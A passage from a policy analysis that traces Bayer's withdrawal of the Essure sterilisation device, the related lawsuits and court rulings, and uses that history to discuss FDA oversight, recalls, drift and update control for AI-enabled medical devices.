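| Sales restriction of April 2018 | Bayer announced its exit 102 days later | Most of the fall in sales came earlier |
| FDA orders of 2016 | US sales fell about 70% afterwards | Lawsuits and publicity grew in the same period |
| Publicity about harm | A Bayer safety chief agreed that safety concerns had hit sales | Much of the news was about the FDA's own actions |
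| Lawsuits | Claimants rose from about 3,700 to 16,000 in under two years | Bayer denied it, and leaving the market did not end existing claims |
| Other contraceptives | Bayer named them | A gradual change in taste is unlikely to cut sales by 70% in two years |

The restriction probably contributed least to the fall in sales. When the FDA announced it, the agency said sales had fallen about 70% since 2016, according to UPI (2018), and it gave the same figure in July, as The Hospitalist reported. Because the figure is rounded, sales could have dropped somewhat further between the two statements, but they could not have collapsed. The restriction may still have affected Bayer's expectations, because the company now had to make sure its customers complied in order to sell a product already in decline.

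Bayer's accounts suggest that it had lowered its expectations for Essure long before. Medical Technology notes that the company recorded a loss of $412 million on Essure in 2016. That was more than a third of what Bayer had paid for Conceptus. A company records such a loss when it expects an asset to earn less than it had assumed. After leaving the other markets in 2017, Bayer also had to cover the fixed costs of manufacturing and training from US sales alone.

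The best evidence that publicity affected Essure's sales comes from a witness on Bayer's side, a doctor who had been the product's medical lead and later its global safety lead. Madden and Lynch report that, under cross-examination in the Australian case, the doctor agreed that the public's safety concerns had directly affected sales and that sales had declined as regulators intervened more. Bayer's claim to have acted for commercial reasons can therefore be true without contradicting the campaigners, because the women's complaints made the product unprofitable whether or not the coils had caused their illnesses.

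Nobody can assign a percentage to each cause, because the FDA's orders generated news, the news brought clients to lawyers, and the lawsuits led to more reports to the FDA. Sales of laparoscopic sterilisation equipment over the same years would help show whether the main cause was that fewer women wanted permanent methods. If it was, those sales should have fallen steeply too.

A product's withdrawal from the market is poor evidence about its safety. In a meta-analysis that Chene cites, Essure's former rival Adiana had a pregnancy rate of 1.6% after correct placement, compared with 0.1% for Essure. But Adiana left the market in 2012 after a legal dispute over infringement between its maker and Conceptus.

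### The last units

Clinics could still implant Essure for more than a year after Bayer's announcement, although Angie Firmalino, a co-founder of the Essure Problems group, responded to it by saying that no more women would be harmed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). AbuDagga (2018), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *FDA Should Ban the Dangerous Female Sterilization Device Essure Immediately!*, wanted the FDA to stop the implantations at once.

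Women continued to receive Essure after Bayer stopped selling it. The Essure group in the FDA-ordered study grew from 307 women on 1 April 2019 (Mezher, 2019, *FDA Updates on Essure Postmarketing Study*) to 340 when enrolment closed that December.

Bayer wrote to the clinics and hospitals that had bought Essure and explained how to return unused units. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA: Nearly All Essure Devices Returned to Bayer* that by January 2020 Bayer knew of only ten still outstanding. In April it told the FDA that it had those back too. It had taken 21 months from the announcement to recover the unused units, even though each was a physical object with a known buyer.

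Bayer's voluntary exit spared the FDA a contested hearing. To withdraw approval, the agency would have had to state in writing why Essure no longer met the standard, and Bayer could have challenged those reasons. Instead, Bayer told women it was leaving the market for business reasons, campaigners told them the campaign had won, and no US authority ruled on which account was right.

### Why FDA approval blocks some lawsuits

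The device's federal approval was also an obstacle to lawsuits by women who believed Essure had injured them. Under the device law, a state may not impose a safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, a rule lawyers call preemption. A jury verdict can count as a state requirement, because the jury has found that the manufacturer should have designed or labelled the product differently.

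A manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends mainly on how its device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient's claims over a pacemaker lead that had 510(k) clearance and had allegedly failed inside her. Clearance had established that the lead was equivalent to an older product, not that it was safe. The federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to devices in general, so a verdict for the patient would not contradict any specific federal requirement. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

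*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its design and label in detail, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without permission. The Court held that federal law barred claims that the company should have designed or labelled the catheter differently. The main exception is a "parallel" claim, in which the company broke a federal rule and state law independently makes it liable for the same conduct. This exception is narrow because the Court held in 2001 that patients cannot sue merely because a company deceived the FDA.

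| Claim | PMA device, such as Essure | 510(k) device |
|---|---|---|
| A safer design was possible | Usually barred | Can usually proceed |
| The label needed a stronger warning than the FDA approved | Usually barred | Can usually proceed |
| The factory departed from the approved specifications | Can proceed | Can proceed |
| The company did not report injuries to the FDA | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

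Bayer used this defence when 92 women sued it in Missouri, arguing that federal approval barred all their claims, according to Neural IT's *St. Louis Court Rules In Favor Of Bayer In An Essure Lawsuit*. The Missouri Supreme Court instead decided the case on jurisdiction, holding that it had none over the claims of the 85 women who lived outside the state. This procedural ruling in Bayer's favour is not evidence about the device.

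California law was more favourable to the women. In 2014, in another case against Medtronic, a state appeals court had held that a patient could sue a manufacturer for failing to send the FDA the injury reports that federal law required. That gave women with Essure a possible way to sue despite *Riegel*, and made Bayer's handling of complaints a legal risk in itself.

### The $1.6 billion settlement

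In August 2020 Bayer agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to resolve roughly 90% of nearly 39,000 US claims, without admitting liability. MPO (2020) reported that the agreements covered the large groups of cases in California state court and federal court in Pennsylvania. Claims Journal's *Bayer to Pay $1.6 Billion to End U.S. Suits Over Contraceptive* (2020) notes that this was more than the $1.1 billion Bayer paid for Conceptus. It also describes the 39,000 claims as lawsuits, but Bayer's figure included claims not yet filed in court.

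The settlement averaged $41,000 to $46,000 per claim before legal fees. The lower figure assumes that the money covers every claim, since Bayer included an allowance for those still outstanding. Medical Technology cites an estimate that about two-thirds of Essure procedures took place in the United States, which would mean some 500,000 women. On that estimate, the settlement cost Bayer about $3,200 per American recipient, including the great majority who never made a claim.

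Bayer did not know that figure in 2018, but it did know that each new patient was a possible claimant. Leaving the market limited the number of women who could make claims later, though it could not remove the existing claims, and the number of claims more than doubled in the following two years. Litigation therefore plausibly played a part in the business decision, although Bayer denied it.

The settlement does not show that Essure caused the injuries, because a company may settle to avoid years of legal costs and the risk of large verdicts even if it expects to win most cases. It also does not show that the claims were weak, since Bayer had a strong federal defence and still settled for more than it had paid to buy the company that developed the device.

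### The Australian judgment

The US preemption rule did not apply in Australia, so a judge there had to decide whether Essure caused the injuries. More than 1,400 women had joined a class action in the Supreme Court of Victoria, according to Barry Nilsson's *Contraceptive class action against Bayer fails* (2025). In December 2024 Justice Keogh ruled for Bayer.

The lead claimant, Patrice Turner, received Essure in 2013 and developed bleeding and pelvic pain that worsened over several years. She had a hysterectomy in 2018, aged 32, and her symptoms stopped. Her lawyers argued that the coils could cause lasting inflammation in some women. They relied on studies of tissue from removed tubes, evidence that the metal corroded and biological explanations of how this could lead to pain. Bayer relied mainly on studies comparing women who had Essure with women who had laparoscopic sterilisation.

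The judge found that the comparative studies were strong evidence against Turner's case, and that the laboratory evidence was "far from compelling". He concluded that the most likely cause of her symptoms was adenomyosis, in which tissue like the womb's lining grows into its muscular wall. Her surgeon had diagnosed it at the time, and her lawyers did not call him as a witness. A hysterectomy cures adenomyosis too, so her recovery could not show whether Essure or adenomyosis had caused her symptoms.

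The judge accepted that the coils could move, perforate organs and release nickel, but he considered these risks small in most cases and the warnings adequate. Turner also claimed that Bayer had failed to warn her, but he was not persuaded that she would have refused the device if she had known of a risk of chronic pain.

Bayer's *Ruling by Supreme Court of Victoria on Essure permanent contraceptive device* describes the 745-page judgment as finding that the weight of scientific evidence shows the device is not defective. The passages on causation that Madden and Lynch quote are more cautious. In them, the court found that Turner had not established that Essure could cause the inflammation she alleged. A claimant has to show that a connection is probable, not just possible. The interim results of the FDA-ordered study, in which pelvic pain was somewhat more common with Essure, are compatible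 with a smaller effect than Turner needed to prove.

No one appealed the judgment, and Bayer considers all Australian cases closed. In England, the High Court has allowed about 200 women to bring a group claim, MedTech Dive reported. That order did not decide whether Essure had injured them.

### What AI makers can expect in court

Most makers of AI-enabled devices have less protection from injury claims than Bayer had. Nearly all of these devices have 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* is the closer precedent, and a patient can usually argue that a safer design or a better warning was possible. It is less certain whether patients can make these claims about De Novo devices, because a court could treat the devices' special controls as specific federal requirements. Makers of software that is not legally a device cannot use the preemption defence, because the preemption clause covers only devices.

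Requiring premarket approval would let the FDA attach conditions to sales by order, but patients injured by the software would then lose many of their legal claims. Stricter review before sale may be worth that loss if the review is good, but Essure's approval gave Bayer legal protection even on questions, such as chronic pain, that its trials could not answer.

The right to sue does little for a patient who cannot prove that the software changed her outcome. Suppose that 100 people die of cancers that image-reading software missed. A radiologist would have acted on a correct alert in 70 of these cases, and earlier treatment would have saved 28 of those 70 patients. The software's errors led to 28 deaths, but each family can show only a 28% chance that a correct alert would have prevented the death. A court that requires each family to prove that the error more likely than not caused the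 death would reject all 100 claims. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but mainly in claims against doctors.

Tens of thousands of women knew they had Essure and could combine their claims. The two TruDi suits show that individual patients have a much harder time even getting the records. So although the law leaves AI makers more exposed to liability than Bayer, they may face less of it in practice, and hospitals should not count on lawsuits to drive a bad tool off the market.

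### How often companies recall AI-enabled devices

A recall is a much more common response to a faulty device than ending sales, and the product stays in use if the recall only requires a correction, such as a software patch. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the FDA's definition of a recall excludes a "market withdrawal". A study of US recalls would therefore not include a company's decision to stop selling a lawful product, as Bayer did with Essure.

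*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical performance study, 2.6% for those with a reported study, and 7.2% for those whose public documents lacked this information.

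Much of that threefold gap may have other causes. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of clinical evidence from the effects of features such as hardware. The results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly devices in two groups are recalled. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
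| Reported problems with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Reports with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No information on clinical studies, compared with a reported study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Only the first interval lies entirely above 1. Ren and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a feature as a risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it raised the recall rate. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The data are consistent with untested devices failing more often, but also with a small difference or none.

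Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report higher numbers in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. They linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, 43.4% of them within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Their model adjusted for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, but not for whether the device included hardware, and that omission might explain part of the stronger result.

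The numbers of recalls differ mainly because Ren and colleagues counted each recalled device once, while Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device. Under Lee's method, a single fault that affected five listed products could add five to the total. Lee and colleagues also searched three months later and used a list with 47 more devices. Those differences seem too small to account for 17 more recalled products, so the teams probably also matched recall records to devices differently. Ren and colleagues took their count of 43 from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), so the two papers do not independently confirm that count.

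Neither Ren's team nor Lee's reports how many recalls were corrections and how many were removals. Ren and colleagues describe the recalled devices as "formally withdrawn from the market", but the data do not establish this. Most software recalls are probably corrections. Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance and found that software design was the listed cause of 68 (42%). A company can usually fix such a fault with an update. For another 37, the company was still investigating the cause.

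Recall counts also miss many repairs. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a supplier that quietly patched an error would appear to have had no recall. They suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Essure's history in Europe shows that an expiry date can take a product off the market, even while the regulator still considers its benefits greater than its risks.

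### Has any AI tool gone the same way as Essure?

No AI-enabled device appears to have followed Essure's full course, from mass complaints to an FDA restriction to the end of sales. This is hard to confirm because a company can retire a program without a recall or a press release. Many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model despite serious criticism.

The nearest example comes from outside device regulation. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down Tessa, a chatbot on its website, after users complained that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. The charity needed no study or hearing to do this. But it was closing its staffed helpline at about the same time, so people who needed support could not simply go back to that.

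### Withdrawing software step by step

To withdraw an AI tool properly, a hospital and its supplier have to do more than switch it off.

| Step | AI tool | Essure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new use | Disable the tool or return to an earlier version | End sales and collect unused stock |
| Find every copy | Check installation records and version logs | Write to every buyer |
| Restore the earlier way of working | Bring back manual checks and the staff to do them | Offer laparoscopic sterilisation, which was still available |
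| Help past patients | Recheck the cases that the tool assessed | Treat symptoms, with surgery if the coils have to come out |

Disabling the tool is the safer choice if nobody yet knows what went wrong. Returning to an earlier version keeps more of the benefit, but only if that version doesn't have the same fault. A hospital that went back from Epic's second sepsis model to the first would get a less accurate alarm. The supplier should keep an isolated copy of the faulty version, because investigators will need it.

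Finding every copy of the software is easy if it runs on the supplier's own servers and much harder if hundreds of hospitals have installed it locally. Some hospitals may have skipped updates, and others may have built the output into their own dashboards. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues examined, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. A recall may stay open only because paperwork is unfinished, or because some customers are still using the faulty product.

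A hospital needs enough staff to restore its earlier workflow. If it reduced manual sepsis checks when it bought the alarm, it needs nurses with time to resume them, ideally before it turns the alarm off. Hospitals should write the fallback plan when they install a tool and practise it occasionally, as they do for power cuts.

Rechecking past patients is the most expensive step. Suppose the new version of the invented cancer detector from the earlier comparison, which found 158 of 200 cancers, had read 20,000 scans before anyone noticed the fault. It left 19,000 unmarked, including the scans of the 42 cancers it missed. A radiologist needs five minutes to reread a scan. The hospital could have radiologists reread all 19,000, or it could first run them through the old version and have radiologists reread only the 1,000 scans that version marks.

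| Recheck | Scans to reread | Radiologist time | Missed cancers found, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unmarked scans | 19,000 | 1,583 hours | 42 |
| Only those that the old version marks | 1,000 | 83 hours | 15 |

The shorter recheck finds all the cancers that the update caused the software to miss, in about a twentieth of the time. It does not find the 27 cancers that neither version detects. Those patients would have been no better off if the hospital had never installed the update, so the shorter recheck is a reasonable first step. In practice, radiologists would already have spotted some of the 42 cancers without help.

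Speed matters most when treatment can still change the outcome. A missed tumour may be curable now but not in six months, and a patient whose insulin assistant has given wrong doses needs a call the same day. Patients whose sepsis an alarm missed will already have recovered or died, so reviewing their records can help explain what happened but cannot prevent the harm.

An Essure device already implanted could not be updated like software. The French regulator, like the FDA, saw no reason to recommend removal to women without symptoms. It advised women with symptoms to see a doctor to check for other illnesses, and to consider surgical removal if the doctor found no other cause.

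After a hospital deletes a program, its risk scores and measurements remain in patients' records. A doctor may later compare a new scan with a tumour size that the faulty software got wrong, and developers may train other models on those records. The hospital should mark the affected results as unreliable but not erase them, since a patient who wants to know why her cancer went unnoticed may have no other evidence that the software read her scan.

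## Handling software that changes after authorisation

The 2018 sales restriction was the 51st supplement to Essure's FDA approval, so the manufacturer had often asked to change the product, its label or its production. But the basic device stayed the same. A complaint from a woman who received Essure in 2008 was therefore also evidence about the inserts other women received in 2016, and the FDA could count complaints from both groups together.

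Two complaints about the same software product may concern quite different programs. Women who had Essure removed had kept it for about four and a half years on average. If a patient complained that long after an image-reading program missed her tumour, and the maker updated the program twice a year, the hospital would be running a version nine updates newer than the one used on her scan.

### Four kinds of change

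An AI tool can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it. Drift is a change in a model's accuracy over time caused by changes in patients, data or practice. The other kinds of change come from the maker, the model itself or another company.

| Kind of tool | What changes | What a complaint has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | The patients, equipment or medical practice around it | Date and hospital |
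| Model updated in versions | The software, on dates the maker chooses | Version |
| Model that learns in use | The model itself, perhaps differently at each hospital | Hospital and exact time, so that investigators can find a stored copy |
| Product built on another company's language model | The language model, the instructions given to it or the documents it searches | Versions of the product and the language model, and the full exchange |

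A product can belong in several rows. A model that learns in use is the hardest to investigate, because ten hospitals could have ten different models after a month, and investigators would learn little about the other models from one hospital's complaints.

In a 2026 study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, Li and colleagues found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had undergone software updates. Some updates probably only fixed a display problem or a security flaw, so the share whose model changed is likely to be smaller. Still, anyone who pools complaints about a radiology AI device has a fair chance of mixing reports about different versions.

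Keeping a model fixed does not solve the problem. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) point out that radiologists can adjust to new scanners and new kinds of patient, while slight differences in the images can disrupt an AI system. They conclude that manufacturers have to update their models to keep them safe.

### A fixed model at the Veterans Health Administration

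The Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate a patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the score to more than five million veterans a year. The VA had built the model from 2016 records, and the researchers used the same formula for every year, so any change in accuracy had to come from outside the model.

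In their main test, Kolla and colleagues flagged the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged veterans who entered hospital or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which they equate to about 18,000 additional false alarms. The table is derived from their yearly figures.

| Scores from December | All veterans who entered hospital or died | Positive predictive value | Share of these veterans the score flagged |
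|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

The last column hardly changes, so the score was about as good at picking out high-risk veterans in 2020 as in 2016. The positive predictive value fell because hospital stays and deaths became rarer. It equals

share of cases flagged × share of veterans who are cases / share of veterans flagged.

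If the score had flagged the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the result would have been 0.484 × 2.97% / 10%, or 14.4%. That accounts for nearly all of the fall. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most or mattered most, and the drift remained.

The researchers associate the drift mainly with the pandemic. But the largest drop came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and they measured outcomes for the later scores in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals. Some other change in care or record-keeping may have contributed.

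Staff who work through the list now find 14 high-risk veterans per 100 names, down from 18. The VA could shorten the list or warn its users, and has little reason to withdraw the score. If the veterans had become harder to rank, it would have needed a new model. The remedy depends on the kind of drift, and no one can tell from a complaint which kind has occurred.

Complaints are also unlikely, because a veteran whom the score flags wrongly may never know. The software was version 2.5 throughout, so a version number on the form would not have helped. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's reporting system has no way to record drift, because a change in the patients is not an adverse event.

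### One bad version among four

Updates create the opposite problem, because the fault may be large but confined to one version. In an invented example, hospitals have used four versions of an image reader that is expected to miss ten serious findings per 10,000 scans.

| Version | Scans | Serious misses | Misses per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 30,000 | 27 | 9 |
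| 1.2 | 10,000 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.3 | 20,000 | 18 | 9 |
| All | 100,000 | 110 | 11 |

Version 1.2 missed two and a half times as many findings as expected at the normal rate. Chance would produce an excess that large in at least one of the four versions less than one time in 5,000. The excess is hard to see in the pooled figures, because the hospitals would expect 100 misses in total at the normal rate, and chance alone would produce 110 or more about one time in six.

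An analyst who had the complaints but not the number of scans would suspect the wrong version, because version 1.0 has the most misses even though it is working normally. If six in ten reports leave out the version, only about ten of version 1.2's 25 misses can be traced to it. An analyst would expect about ten from a sound version, so one who forgot about the incomplete reports would see nothing wrong.

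Separating versions makes rare harms harder to detect, because each version has fewer uses. The monthly test described earlier took about five months on average to detect a doubled miss rate at one hospital. A supplier that updates its product every three months would usually have replaced the bad version by then, and nobody would think to recheck the patients it had misread. Hospitals can shorten the delay by pooling their data on each version. They can also combine versions that differ only in ways that could not affect the result, such as colour scheme, provided the supplier tells them what changed.

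### What a predetermined change control plan allows

If the FDA reviewed every update in advance, manufacturers would put off useful ones. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by describing future changes that, once the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer may make to a device without a new submission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

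Section 515C of the device law, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a plan for future changes to a PMA or 510(k) device. The FDA may authorise the plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes, so a company cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended after a change. Competitors who want to use the device as a predicate must compare theirs with the version from before the changes.

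The FDA finalised guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making the change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the company will release the update and tell users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

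An invented plan for a cancer-detecting image reader might look like this.

| Planned change | Test before release | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer scans | Both versions read 5,000 scans that the developers have never seen, 1,000 of them with cancer | Detects no less than two percentage points below the authorised version, overall and in each age group |
| Accept images from another make of scanner | The program reads scans from that scanner with confirmed diagnoses | Same detection rate and no more false alarms |
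| Adjust the alert threshold | The company recalculates misses and false alarms | Detection stays between 88% and 94% |

The company would release each update to three hospitals first, announce what had changed, and keep the previous version available.

The first pass mark has to compare each update with the authorised version. If it compared each update with the one before, five updates could each lose two percentage points and lower detection from 90% to 80% without breaking a rule. The developers also need fresh test scans from time to time, or they will gradually tune the model to the old ones.

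A version for children's scans, one that reports without a radiologist, or a retrained model that failed its test would fall outside this plan and under the ordinary rules. The maker of a 510(k) device then needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in the intended use. Otherwise, the company can document its reasons and release the update without asking the FDA. If it releases a change without a required clearance, it is selling the device illegally. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from November 2026, warns that retraining by hospitals and updates outside the plan may alter liability and require new validation.

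Authorised changes create no new FDA record, which makes complaints harder to investigate. The agency and the public can see that a plan exists, but not which version was running on a given date. A public log of versions and release dates would provide this information at almost no cost to the manufacturer.

### Whether a signal should suspend the plan

Section 515C does not automatically suspend a plan when complaints accumulate, but there is a good case for doing so. The FDA accepted the plan because it trusted the company's tests to catch a bad update, and accumulating complaints are a reason to doubt those tests. Further updates also make the investigation harder, because they can leave too few hospitals using the suspect version. The FDA's study of Essure had a similar problem when too few women wanted the device.

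But a complete freeze could keep patients exposed to the fault. In the example above, version 1.3 brought the miss rate back to normal, and a freeze during version 1.2 would have blocked it. A freeze would also stop a company from correcting drift.

A partial suspension seems better. Once there is a signal, the company would stop adding scanners, patient groups and functions. It could still release an update meant to correct the suspected fault, after telling the FDA and running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. The FDA could write this rule into the plan when it authorises the device, since it may already attach notification and performance requirements.

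### Products that depend on another company's model

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer decides what will change and when. A company that builds its product on a foundation model (a general-purpose AI system that others adapt to particular tasks) may control neither. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how a plan must specify changes in advance even though updates to these models are hard to specify.

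The manufacturer can at least test for changes it did not make. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect a cloud supplier's unannounced update. A rough calculation suggests that it would detect an update that greatly increased errors. Suppose a product answers 500 standard questions each night and normally gets 4%, or 20, wrong. The number would usually vary by chance between 11 and 29. If an update doubled the error rate to 8%, the product would make about 40 errors, and the company would see the change by morning. The test would miss any new error that the 500 questions do not cover.

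The FDA has suggested that developers of foundation models could submit confidential files on their models, which device makers could cite in their own applications with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, a file could include the origin of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe. Filing would be voluntary, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA sees limited incentive for developers to disclose.

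Such files would spare FDA reviewers from assessing the same model many times, but would do less for a hospital with a complaint, because the hospital could not read them. The hospital would benefit more if the device maker required its supplier by contract to keep a named version running, give notice before changing it and preserve the logs. The logs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so investigators may never reproduce a harmful answer that nobody recorded.

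AI agents require a longer record because they plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software as tools. If an agent reads a blood result, looks up a dose and sends an order, a wrong dose could come from any of the three steps, so a complaint about the final order is of little use without a record of all three. The FDA is considering tests of whether agents recognise errors in their tools and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

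### The FDA's consultations of 2025 and 2026

The FDA has twice asked the public how it should monitor such products. On 30 September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including performance measures, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

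The replies disagreed about whether existing rules are enough. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, argued that the quality rules already provide robust monitoring mechanisms and that duplicative requirements could undermine safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association wrote that existing frameworks do not yet fully account for drift, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the limited resources of rural hospitals. The VA's experience supports the hospitals on drift, because a quality system that checks whether software still matches its specification would not have flagged a model whose formula never changed.

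On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, and the agency left open whether its ideas would need new legislation. The paper sorts device functions by how independently they act and by how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing the user, to acting under supervision or alone. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples.

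| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction. It would also count false alarms as well as missed problems, because a tool that sends everybody to the emergency department wastes care and frightens patients, even though it never misses a heart attack.

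The scheme is sensible but incomplete. Covington points out that it does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each position on the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how a company describes its product leads to a large difference in requirements. Companies would then design their products to avoid the stricter requirements. This worry is reasonable because the exclusion for decision support already makes a product's legal status depend partly on its documentation.

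The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups are right about new versions, which developers can test before release, but less so about drift, because a developer may not know that a hospital has opened a stroke unit or replaced its scanners. Hospitals would have to share enough data for the developer to notice.

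Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### Accepting less evidence before sale

The most consequential question in the FDA's 2026 paper is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the main monitoring options. The company could periodically repeat the tests the device passed before sale, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, although those systems would need testing too.

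Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before sale for monitoring after it, and proposed this at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics makes its money from such companies, but its point about prediction is sound. No test on the VA's 2016 records could have shown how many veterans would enter hospital in 2020.

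Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has endorsed similar trades in guidance on PMA and De Novo devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Essure's approval was somewhat similar, since the FDA let sales begin before the five-year follow-up was complete. Its later history shows how promises of follow-up can fail.

| What happened with Essure | What monitoring of software would need |
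|---|---|
| The five-year follow-up had no comparison group | A comparison chosen before sale, such as hospitals that install the tool later |
| The FDA ordered a comparative study 13 years after approval | Monitoring from the first day of use |
| The study enrolled 24% of its target for Essure | Data from ordinary use, without recruitment |
| Half the women left the study early | Automatic links to later diagnoses |
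| No final results were public ten years after the order | A date on which permission to sell ends if the data do not arrive |

Software can meet the middle three conditions more easily than an implant could. A company can record every use from the start, without having to persuade patients to fill in questionnaires for five years. The first and last conditions depend on the regulator. The FDA would have to insist on a comparison group while the company was eager to launch, and it has no simple way to make a 510(k) clearance expire.

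How much harm the trade causes depends mostly on how quickly monitoring finds problems. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A study of 500 patients before sale would have a 61% chance of including no such case. If hospitals then used the tool 10,000 times a week, it would harm about ten patients a week. Monitoring that found the problem in four weeks would allow about 40 injuries, while monitoring as slow as the Essure study, whose first results came about four years after the order, would allow about 2,000. This suggests that, as a condition of the trade, the company should have to show before launch that its monitoring can detect a planted error within a set number of weeks.

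A gradual launch would limit the damage further. If the FDA first allowed the tool in a few hospitals that together used it 500 times a week, four weeks of undetected harm would mean two injuries instead of 40. Detection would take longer with fewer patients, so the FDA should add hospitals as evidence accumulates. For a tool that acts alone and could kill, even two injuries may be too many, and the FDA should keep asking for a prospective study.

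### Whether quick repair makes withdrawal unnecessary

A defender of AI tools could reply that Essure is a misleading precedent because nobody could repair it. A software company can correct a fault and send the new version to every customer within days. Withdrawal would then deprive patients of a useful tool because of a fault that had already been corrected.

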